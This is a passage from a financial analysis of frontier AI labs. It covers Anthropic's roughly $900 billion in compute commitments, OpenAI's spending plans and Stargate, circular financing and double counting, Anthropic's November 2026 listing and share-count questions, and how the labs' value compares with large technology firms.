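The estimates of about $800 billion include $125–150 billion for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive from 2028, but Anthropic's own total leaves these chips out. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company expects to pay another $150–175 billion under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating MarketWatch's $807 billion figure as a measure of fixed liabilities.

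Without those arrangements, the contracts named in October total about $644 billion, using the updated Google figure, which leaves roughly $257 billion of the $900.9 billion unexplained. Smaller deals account for some of it, such as a $10 billion contract for a Norwegian data centre and a $9.1 billion, 20-year deal with Riot Platforms, both listed in Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. UA.News also mentions $125.2 billion of lease payments under the Anthropic Direct plan, in which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. These payments could explain about half the gap, unless they overlap with the Broadcom leases, which also run for five years.

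Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's own total depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval. SpaceX could account for more than half of that amount. Subtracting it from the total leaves about $687 billion that Anthropic has to pay if its suppliers deliver. Infobae's figure comes from the 2 November amendment, when the total was $895.4 billion, so the $687 billion estimate assumes that the conditional part did not change in the following week.

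The payments stretch over almost two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in $68 billion of revenue, slightly less than the first year's bill. After that year, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing, so it can get through the first year comfortably, but after that it needs much higher revenue or a lot more outside money.

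Anthropic's revenue has been growing fast enough to make this possible, with third-quarter sales about twelve times those of a year earlier. But Kahn reports that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that its backlog of contracted future revenue was about $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic has promised its suppliers more than eighty times that amount.

### OpenAI's plans and Stargate

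OpenAI has announced larger totals with less detail. It has only filed confidentially for a listing, so investors can't look up its contracts in a public prospectus as they can Anthropic's.

By October 2025 OpenAI had signed deals for about 26 gigawatts of computing capacity that might cost more than $1 trillion, according to Geo News' *Anthropic to use Google's AI chips worth tens of billions* (2025). The industry describes the size of data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. Executives estimate that one gigawatt of computing costs roughly $50 billion, so 26 gigawatts would cost about $1.3 trillion. This is the price of the finished capacity and doesn't show what OpenAI would owe if it changed its mind. Its agreement with Nvidia, for 10 gigawatts, began as a letter of intent, which is much less binding than an order.

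A few weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. The company's later figures run only through 2030, so they aren't directly comparable. They rose from $600 billion to $750 billion and then $856 billion. If the $1.4 trillion were spread evenly, about $875 billion would fall in the five years to the end of 2030. On that basis, OpenAI cut its plans by about a third and has since reversed nearly all of that cut. If it had always meant to spend more in the later years, the cut was smaller.

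These totals include both contracts and intentions. Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's spending target for 2030 also covers computing it hopes to buy but has not ordered. OpenAI has revised that target three times in about a year, which would have been hard to do if most of the money had been committed in contracts like Anthropic's with Amazon.

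Stargate is an announced plan, and CNA reports that OpenAI expects to share the $500 billion cost with Oracle, MGX and the investment company SoftBank. OpenAI's part overlaps with the company's other totals, so adding them together would count some of the money twice. The partners aimed for 10 gigawatts, and in September 2025 OpenAI said that the sites chosen so far would provide nearly 7. At that time only the campus in Abilene, Texas, was running, and only in part. The complete campus is planned to provide 1.2 gigawatts, about an eighth of the target. Building has continued since then, so the working share is now larger, but the list of chosen sites greatly overstates how much of Stargate exists.

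### Counting the same dollars twice

Adding up announcements makes the money behind AI look much larger than it is, because the same money can be counted more than once. Suppose a lab promises to buy $100 billion of computing from a cloud company. The cloud company buys equipment to serve the lab, some of it from a chipmaker, which then invests in the lab.

| Announcement | Amount | Where the money comes from |
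|---|---|---|
| The lab's commitment | $100 billion | The lab |
| The cloud company's backlog | $100 billion | The same payments from the lab |
| The cloud company's capex | $60 billion | The cloud company, which recovers it from the lab's payments |
| The chipmaker's sales | $40 billion | The cloud company's capex |
| The chipmaker's investment in the lab | $10 billion | The chipmaker, whose cash helps the lab pay |
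| Sum of the headlines | $310 billion | |

The lab will pay $100 billion. The chipmaker is providing $10 billion of that, so the lab has to get the other $90 billion from customers, lenders and other investors.

The $60 billion of capex still matters because the cloud company spends it early, while the lab pays over many years. If the lab fails halfway through, the cloud company owns data centres without a tenant. Capex therefore measures what companies have already put at risk, while the commitment measures what the lab has promised, and adding the two does not give a meaningful total.

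Anthropic's contracts appear in its suppliers' accounts in the same way. TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* reported that the six-year deal, worth about $45 billion, came weeks before Nscale's planned American listing and added to the backlog Nscale could show investors. Google's cloud backlog, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, includes Anthropic's commitment but doesn't list it separately, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Adding that backlog to Anthropic's $900.9 billion counts many of the same payments twice. The same analysis describes a company with about $35 billion of debt that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The details are spread across the filings of four other companies.

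### Circular financing

Amazon, for example, both supplies Anthropic and invests in it. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to Mint's *Explained*. It has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division. The two companies announced much of this together in April 2026, when Anthropic committed more than $100 billion and Amazon invested $5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

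Amazon earns revenue when Anthropic rents computers from it, and its stake in Anthropic becomes more valuable when Anthropic's valuation rises. Before the April investment, Amazon had put in about $8 billion, and it valued the resulting stake at roughly $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that this arrangement removes a normal check on spending. An ordinary investor wants a young company to keep its computing bill down, but Amazon profits from a high bill, and the high bill helps justify a higher valuation in the next funding round. Grogan also objects that Amazon used internal models to value its stake, and concludes that the circular structure behind the labs' valuations is collapsing.

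The prediction has not come true so far. Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion when Grogan wrote in March 2026, and it ended its first day of trading at more than four times that. Outside investors also played a large part in setting the price. They supplied most of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May, since only $15 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, according to GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that helped lead the round. But Grogan's point about incentives doesn't depend on a collapse, because Amazon still has less reason than most investors to complain about Anthropic's computing bill.

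The arrangement can also be only partly circular. If Amazon invests the full $20 billion and provides the full $15 billion, and the two do not overlap, its total will reach $48 billion. That is 44% of what Anthropic has to pay Amazon, so at least $62 billion must come from elsewhere. Circular financing can fund a lab for a few years, but customers eventually have to pay for the computing.

The greater danger is that one disappointment could hurt the same companies in several ways. PitchBook (2026) notes that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest sources of revenue, so if either pulled back, Anthropic's funding and sales would fall together. Much of that revenue comes from customers who buy Claude through the cloud companies, and 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Yeni Şafak reports that if AI earns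 less than expected, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

A supplier can take on a customer's risk without paying anything at first, as Broadcom has done for Anthropic. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company sells the equipment, and if the sale raises less than 72.5% of the debt, Broadcom pays enough to reach that level, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Under a separate agreement, Broadcom may also lend Anthropic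 up to $42 billion towards its lease payments.

Epoch AI explains that lenders accept a lower return when Broadcom shares the risk, because it has a longer record and more varied income than Anthropic. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, also thinks Broadcom needs such deals to compete with Nvidia, which supports financing for some of its own customers. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, points out that guarantees may protect each lender while concentrating risk in the financial system. Broadcom would probably have to pay just when demand for its chips was weak, and the chips might then sell for very little.

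### A range for total committed capital

The best way to avoid double counting is to count each promised payment only on the books of the lab that will make it. This leaves out suppliers' backlogs, the data centres they build to fulfil their contracts with the labs, and their investments in the labs.

By this rule, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed between $0.7 trillion and $1.9 trillion. The lower figure includes only Anthropic's $687 billion of firm contracts. The upper figure adds Anthropic's cancellable and conditional contracts, up to $175 billion of its deals without a fixed price, and all of OpenAI's $856 billion target.

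The lower figure is too low for the two labs together because it includes none of OpenAI's commitments. Adding only OpenAI's $250 billion contract with Microsoft would raise it to about $940 billion, if the contract's terms have not changed. The upper figure overstates binding commitments because it counts all of OpenAI's planned spending as if it were already under contract.

Neither figure includes what Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese companies will spend on their own models. These companies have long-term leases and orders too, but their best-known figures are yearly budgets, which they can change more easily than Anthropic can leave its contract with Amazon. Adding those budgets to the range would also count some money twice, because part of Alphabet's and SpaceX's spending pays for computers that Anthropic has agreed to rent.

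## What the frontier labs are worth

Anthropic and OpenAI need outside money to pay for the computing they have ordered, and their valuations determine how much ownership they give up to raise it. A lab that needs $50 billion must sell a tenth of itself at a valuation of $500 billion, but only a twentieth at $1 trillion.

| Lab | Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2023 | $10 billion from Microsoft, over several years | about $29 billion |
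| | Early 2024 | None (staff sold existing shares) | about $86 billion |
| | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| | March 2025 | up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| | October 2025 | None (staff sold $6.6 billion of shares) | $500 billion |
| | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| | November 2026 | $11 billion, of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic | May 2023 | $450 million | about $4 billion |
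| | Early 2024 | $750 million | about $18 billion |
| | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| | November 2026 (listing) | $117.6 billion | $1.5 trillion, fully diluted |

The figures up to February 2026 come from company announcements or press reports at the time. The table leaves out money that Amazon and Google put into Anthropic between rounds, much of it as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

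Anthropic's valuation in May 2023 was less than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its valuation first passed OpenAI's with the May 2026 funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation in its latest round, then cut both figures during a fall in AI shares. Most reports say it has raised $11 billion so far, though Interfax-Ukraine cites a CNBC figure of $15 billion. The $1.25 trillion valuation is still 47% above the one from March.

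### Anthropic's several values

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion and the total, including the private sale to suppliers, to $119.5 billion. The founders received about $2 billion of that for their own shares. The company received $117.6 billion, not far short of the $141.1 billion that Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* says it had raised before the listing.

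News reports on the same day differed by hundreds of billions of dollars on the company's value. Some of the difference came from changes in the share price, and the rest from how many shares the reporters counted.

| Moment | Share price | Existing shares only | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| High, 19 November | $115.10 | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
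| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Close, 4 December | $126.00 | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives the share counts behind the two columns. At $83 a share, they match the $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. About 13.2 billion shares existed after the sale, before the banks used their option to buy more. The fully diluted count adds 1.77 billion that staff can buy under options, 1.07 billion promised to staff who stay long enough, and 2.05 billion set aside for future awards.

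The first two additions are reasonable. Staff pay an average of only $2.91 a share under their options, so they will almost certainly exercise them. Counting the 2.05 billion shares set aside is harder to justify, because Anthropic will issue them for work not yet done. Without them, the company was worth about $1.33 trillion at the offer price. The fully diluted count also includes about 847 million shares held by Anthropic's own subsidiary, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Those shares don't add to Anthropic's value, because the company in effect owns them itself.

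Which shares to count depends on the comparison. Market values for companies such as Microsoft and Apple normally include only existing shares, so the matching figure for Anthropic's first close is $1.3 trillion, not the $1.75 trillion in most headlines. Private valuations are usually fully diluted, meaning they also count shares that could be issued later. Buyers in May paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, and dividing $965 billion by that price gives 16.4 billion shares, many more than existed even after the listing. Anthropic's value has therefore grown from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion.

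Confusion over the share count began before the shares started trading. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found headlines from a single day with valuations ranging from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, all based on the same proposed range of $70 to $78 a share.

Investors also revised their valuations quickly. The Paypers (2026) reports that in early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, when some suggested $1.1 trillion. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that two weeks later, buyers asked for nearly seven times the shares on offer at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

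The suppliers in the private sale had agreed to put in $26 billion at whatever price the public offering set, according to capefearadvisors. Their investment, more than a fifth of the money raised, is therefore not evidence of what they thought a share was worth.

### Why a private valuation can be too high

A private valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share, but investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which come with rights that ordinary shares lack.

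Suppose the investors who bought Alder's 10 million new shares, paying $1 billion at a valuation of $100 billion, have the right to get their money back first if the company is taken over. If a buyer later pays only $40 billion for Alder, those investors still receive $100 a share, while the other 990 million shares split the remaining $39 billion and get about $39 each. A share with that protection is worth more than one without it, so the ordinary shares were worth less than $100 each from the start, and Alder was worth less than $100 billion.

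*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) measured how much this matters for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It took the terms of their shares from legal filings and used a financial model to value each class of share separately. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Almost half were worth less than $1 billion once the rights attached to each class were taken into account.

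One example is the payments company Square. In 2014 it sold preferred shares at $15.46, which implied a valuation of $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share if it went public. It listed a year later at $9 and had to give those investors extra shares to make up the difference.

If OpenAI were overvalued by 48%, it would be worth about $845 billion rather than $1.25 trillion. That figure is a guess, because the size of the error depends on the round's terms, which OpenAI has not published. A simple right to get $11 billion back first would matter little in a company this large, but a promise like Square's could matter much more, especially with a listing planned for 2027.

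A simpler weakness of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is that investors have bought only 0.9% of the company at that price, for $11 billion. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* describes the company's difficulty in raising the rest, and reports that some analysts think it may have to accept a lower valuation. OpenAI has therefore struggled to sell even 1.6% of itself at $1.25 trillion, and a much larger stake would probably sell at a lower valuation still.

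Anthropic's listing offers one check on a private valuation. The public paid 41% more per share than investors had in May, and the lowest price in the first two weeks was still 25% above May's. This is evidence against the idea that private investors had pushed Anthropic's price far beyond what anyone else would pay. It doesn't prove that $965 billion was the right valuation in May, because revenue grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters.

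### What a small float does to a listed price

The problem of small stakes can remain after a listing, because the public may be able to trade only a small part of the company's shares. Anthropic's offering was 1,127 million shares, only about 8% of the total. Amazon and Alphabet together own about 28%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Neither sold in the offering, and Amazon has to hold its shares for another six months to a year.

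With so few shares for sale, the most enthusiastic investors can buy them all, and the price they pay is used to value the other 92%. Investors who think the price is too high can borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, but a small float leaves few to borrow.

Index funds add to the demand because they have to buy the shares in their index, whatever the price. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December. The research firm Intropic expects such funds to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by year-end, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

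The results can be absurd. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, which made handheld computers, and kept the rest to give to its own shareholders later. Each 3Com share entitled its owner to about one and a half Palm shares, so it should have been worth at least as much as they were. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, calculated that after Palm's first day of trading the two share prices implied a value of minus $22 billion for everything else 3Com owned. The rest of 3Com was profitable and had cash in the bank, so the negative value came from investors paying too much for the few Palm shares they could get.

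There is nothing as clear-cut for Anthropic, but its share price has swung widely. It fell below the offer price on 24 November, as CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports, and reached $73.85 the next day. By 4 December it had closed at $126, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). The rise added nearly $700 billion to the value of the existing shares in nine days. Investors traded almost 380 million shares, a third of the float, on 30 November alone, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). News that day included Anthropic's addition to MSCI's indices, so the small float cannot explain the whole movement.

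SpaceX had a similar start. Its shares rose from $135 in June to more than $200, fell to about $108, and were back near $135 by November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

A high share price helps a lab that needs cash, even if the price is high partly because few shares are available. At $126 a share, Anthropic could have raised its $117.6 billion by issuing about a third fewer new shares. But a sale that size would nearly double the float, which might push the price down.

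### Labs without a price of their own

Several frontier labs have no valuation of their own because they belong to larger companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $400–650 million, and it has had no market price since. Outsiders cannot work out its value from Alphabet's accounts, because the gains from its research are included in the results of the search and cloud divisions. The same is true of Meta's lab, because much of what its AI earns is counted as advertising revenue.

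xAI did have a price until February 2026, when SpaceX took it over in exchange for shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so this was not a price that two independent parties had bargained over. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the combined company at about $1.95 trillion in November. If xAI still made up a fifth of it, the lab would be worth $390 billion, but that share could easily have changed.

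Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at offer prices that valued each at about $6.5 billion. Their shares rose several-fold within weeks. Even at ten times the offer price, each would be worth less than a twentieth of Anthropic's value at its listing. DeepSeek was built inside a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and had no outside investors in its first years, so it had no valuation. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent develop their models in-house, as Google and Meta do.

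The lack of a price is weak evidence of what these labs can spend. Alphabet funds DeepMind, so DeepMind does not have to sell shares to investors.

### Price and revenue

Dividing a lab's valuation by its revenue shows how much growth investors expect. The ratio depends heavily on which measure of revenue is used, and only the annual figures in Anthropic's prospectus are audited. The table uses fully diluted values for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI.

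| Revenue measure | Revenue | Audited? | Multiple at November valuation | Multiple on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Yes | 327 | 500 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 times four | $68 billion | No | 22 | 34 |
| Anthropic, run rate on 31 October | $81 billion | No | 19 | 28 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 times four | about $40 billion | No, press reports | 31 | – |
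| OpenAI, annualised revenue in November | $50 billion | No, press reports | 25 | – |
| OpenAI, forecast for 2026 | $35 billion | No, company forecast | 36 | – |

*Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. These are the only audited figures, but they are also the least useful, because a company growing that fast is very different from what it was a year earlier.

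OpenAI's annualised revenue figure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). At the end of September it was close to $50 billion, about 25% more than four times the company's revenue for that quarter. Growth during the quarter explains some of the gap, because the annualised figure reflects the latest sales while the quarter's revenue includes the weaker early weeks. But Anthropic grew about as fast over the same three months, and its annualised figure was only about 5% above four times its quarterly revenue. The two labs' annualised figures are therefore a poor basis for comparing them. OpenAI's figure had stopped rising by the end of November, when it was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

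Buyers at Anthropic's listing paid less per dollar of quarterly revenue than OpenAI's investors had two weeks earlier, even though OpenAI loses far more. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion including share awards to staff, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. By 4 December the two companies' price-to-revenue multiples were close, but only Anthropic's price had changed, and OpenAI's was set before the news of its missed target.

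Anthropic's net losses of $66.3 billion in the second quarter and $23.3 billion in the third mostly reflect its rising valuation. As the valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed to holders of its convertible notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Its operations made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, five to seven times its third-quarter rate, and a gross margin of 40–50% to justify its $965 billion valuation from May. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, and PitchBook estimated it at about 44% in the second quarter. If the margin fell below 35%, the company's fair value would drop by 70–81%. If the required revenue rose in proportion to the valuation, justifying the $1.5 trillion offer valuation would take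 roughly $540–700 billion in 2030.

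## How large the gap is between the labs and the large technology firms

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, nine large technology firms were together worth $25.3 trillion, about eight times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. At the start of 2023, the same nine firms were worth about 220 times as much as the two labs.

| Trillions of dollars | Start of 2023 | January 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
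|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2.07 | 3.70 | 5.1 |
| Microsoft | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.7 |
| Nvidia | 0.36 | 3.66 | 3.5 |
| Alphabet | 1.15 | 2.41 | 3.3 |
| Amazon | 0.86 | 2.39 | 2.8 |
| SpaceX | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| Broadcom | 0.23 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| TSMC | 0.39 | 1.14 | 1.7 |
| Meta | 0.32 | 1.59 | 1.6 |
| **Nine firms** | **7.31** | **19.49** | **25.3** |
| OpenAI | 0.029 | 0.157 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 0.004 | 0.018 | 1.8 |
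| **Two labs** | **0.033** | **0.175** | **3.05** |
| **Ratio** | **222** | **111** | **8.3** |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Morris's *Anthropic becomes world's 7th most valuable company with $1.8 trn valuation* gives all the November values except those for OpenAI and Meta. Marketplace's figures for Microsoft and Nvidia on the same day are slightly higher and would add $0.2 trillion to the total. Meta was too small for Morris's list of ten. MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) COO Sells 837 Shares of Stock* puts it at $1.56 trillion six days later, and the share price in wallstreet-online's *Meta legt neue Aktienstruktur auf Eis* (2026) implies almost the same value on the 19th.

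The January 2025 values for Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom come from Fortune (2025). The other early figures are approximate. They are share prices multiplied by share counts, except for SpaceX, whose early values come from private share sales. The labs' values come from funding rounds, except Anthropic's November 2026 value.

### How far the gap has closed

The gap between the two labs and the nine technology firms has closed by 96% as a ratio since the start of 2023, but it has tripled in dollars because the nine firms started from a much higher base. The firms added $18 trillion in value in under four years, while the labs added $3 trillion.

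| Date | Nine firms | Two labs | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | $7.3 trillion | $0.03 trillion | 222 | $7.3 trillion |
| January 2025 | $19.5 trillion | $0.18 trillion | 111 | $19.3 trillion |
| July 2025 | $21.2 trillion | $0.36 trillion | 59 | $20.8 trillion |
| About July 2026 | $26.9 trillion | $1.82 trillion | 15 | $25.1 trillion |
| 19 November 2026 | $25.3 trillion | $3.05 trillion | 8.3 | $22.3 trillion |
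| 4 December 2026 | $24.8 trillion | $3.55 trillion | 7.0 | $21.3 trillion |

The July 2025 row uses the list in Voronoi (2025), plus about $0.4 trillion for SpaceX. The next row uses an undated list from the broker iTiger. For December, Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap* gives new values for the five largest firms, and the other four keep their November values.

Since the summer of 2026, the gap has narrowed in dollars as well. Nvidia and Alphabet each lost more than a trillion dollars in market value between July and November, while Anthropic went public at a much higher valuation than the one it had received six months earlier.

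The January 2025 ratio of 111 is probably too high. Anthropic's latest completed round was almost a year old by then, and within three months both labs had raised money at much higher valuations. Using those valuations, the January ratio would be 54. Some of the rise probably happened before January, so the labs' value grew more smoothly than the table suggests.

The November ratio uses Anthropic's fully diluted value. Counting only existing shares lowers that value to $1.3 trillion and raises the ratio from 8.3 to 9.9. On that basis Anthropic would have been outside the world's top ten, rather than seventh as Morris ranks it.

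The claim that labs are small compared with the large technology firms is much weaker than it was in 2023. OpenAI, for example, is now worth more than three quarters as much as Meta.

### Correcting for cross-holdings

Some of the labs' value is counted on both sides of the ratio, because large technology firms own parts of the labs. Anyone who buys a Microsoft share, for example, also buys a small indirect stake in OpenAI.

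Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the lab reorganised itself in October 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so the new investors received 14.3% of the company. If Microsoft bought none of those shares, its stake shrank to 85.7% of its former size:

27% × 0.857 = 23.1%

The $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November reduced this to about 22.9%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake is worth:

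22.9% × $1.25 trillion = $286 billion

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is worth $286 billion at the price of OpenAI's latest funding round. If investors value the stake at that price, almost 8% of Microsoft's $3.7 trillion market value is OpenAI's value counted a second time, and the rest of Microsoft is worth about $3.4 trillion. If they think the price is too high, Microsoft's market value includes less than $286 billion for the stake.

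Amazon and Alphabet together held about 28% of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $360 billion at the first day's closing price. Smaller holdings add little to that total. AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought shares in the $26 billion private sale, according to *Anthropic blows past $2tn in Nasdaq debut, tops SpaceX's June listing* (2026), but all the shares in that sale were worth only about $30 billion at the close.

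| Treatment of the $0.65 trillion in stakes | Large firms | Labs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them on both sides | $25.3 trillion | $3.05 trillion | 8.3 |
| Count them only as lab value | $24.65 trillion | $3.05 trillion | 8.1 |
| Leave them out altogether | $24.65 trillion | $2.40 trillion | 10.3 |

A comparison of the two groups' size as businesses should count the large firms' stakes in the labs only once, as part of the labs' value, which changes the ratio very little. A comparison of the wealth of the large firms' shareholders with that of the labs' other owners should also subtract the stakes from the labs' value, which widens the gap. The stakes would matter more in a crash than they do to the ratio. If OpenAI's valuation halved, Microsoft would lose about $143 billion on its stake, not counting any loss from selling less computing to OpenAI.

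### How much of the large firms' value is a bet on AI

The $25.3 trillion greatly overstates what investors have staked on AI, since Apple would still sell phones and Amazon would still deliver parcels if AI progress stopped. Three methods of estimating the AI portion give widely different results.

A simple estimate of AI's contribution to the nine firms' value is all their growth since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By November 2026 they had gained $18 trillion, or 71% of their total value at that point.

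This method gives implausible results for individual companies. Nvidia gained $3.1 trillion, mostly by selling chips for AI, and Apple gained $3.0 trillion while spending little on AI, yet the method counts them as nearly equal bets on AI. It also measures gains from a low point, because technology shares fell heavily in 2022. Meta lost almost two thirds of its value that year, so some of its later gain was a recovery.

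Shares in general have risen too. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stood at about 3,840 at the end of 2022 and at 7,344.73 on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Alphabet shares lead Wall Street gains*. If the nine firms had only kept pace with the index, they would be worth about $14 trillion, so their extra gain was a little over $11 trillion. But most of the nine are in the index and make up a large part of it, so AI also helped to raise the index. Subtracting its whole rise therefore removes some of the AI gain that the method is meant to measure.

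**Value beyond what non-AI earnings would support.** Another approach is to estimate what a company would be worth on its other business alone and treat the rest as the bet on AI. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, use a related measure to look for a bubble. They call it residual exuberance:

residual exuberance = log(market price) − log(estimated fundamental value)

Their measure of fundamental value includes the profits a company can reasonably expect from AI, so the residual measures possible overpricing. To measure the whole bet on AI, fundamental value has to exclude those profits. This makes a large difference for Nvidia. In the quarter to April 2026, $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion in revenue came from data centres. If its value divides in the same proportion, about $3.2 trillion of its $3.5 trillion depends on data centres, most of them for AI. Those sales are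 real, so this doesn't show that Nvidia is overpriced.

The method is much harder to apply to a company that mixes AI with its ordinary business. MarketBeat puts Meta's price at 20.79 times its yearly earnings. If a similar company without AI would be worth 20 times earnings, the AI premium is 4% of Meta's value, or about $60 billion. If it would be worth 15 times earnings, the premium is 28%, or about $430 billion. Nobody can observe the right multiple, because Meta uses AI to choose advertisements and there is no version of the company without AI to compare it with.

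Wang and Chen acknowledge this weakness, which economists call the joint-test problem. A large residual can mean that investors have paid too much, or that the analyst's model left something out, such as a product the company has not yet launched. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market, especially private labs with very high valuations and application companies that make little profit. They wrote in May 2026, before one of those labs, Anthropic, went public and had a public market price.

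Alphabet shows that the earnings figure itself can mislead. Its market value of $3.3 trillion is about 31 times its third-quarter profit of $26.2 billion, scaled up to a year. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* gives a price-earnings ratio of only about 15, which makes the stock look cheap and suggests that ordinary profits support most of its value. The lower ratio probably counts large investment gains as earnings, including gains on Alphabet's stake in Anthropic. If so, a rise in Anthropic's value makes Alphabet look less dependent on AI.

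The change in a company's share price after AI news reflects how much investors think the news matters to that company. In the best-known case, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, which was then the largest one-day loss for any company.

A week earlier, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well on many tests as OpenAI's best available model. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 used less than $6 million of chip time. That figure left out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and on Monday investors sold shares in companies that would suffer if AI needed fewer chips. Nvidia and Broadcom shares each fell by 17%, and TSMC's American shares fell by 13%.

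The simplest way to turn the fall into an estimate of Nvidia's AI value is:

fall in value = AI part of the value × share of that part destroyed by the news

Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion, and the fall is known. The share destroyed isn't known, and the answer depends entirely on it.

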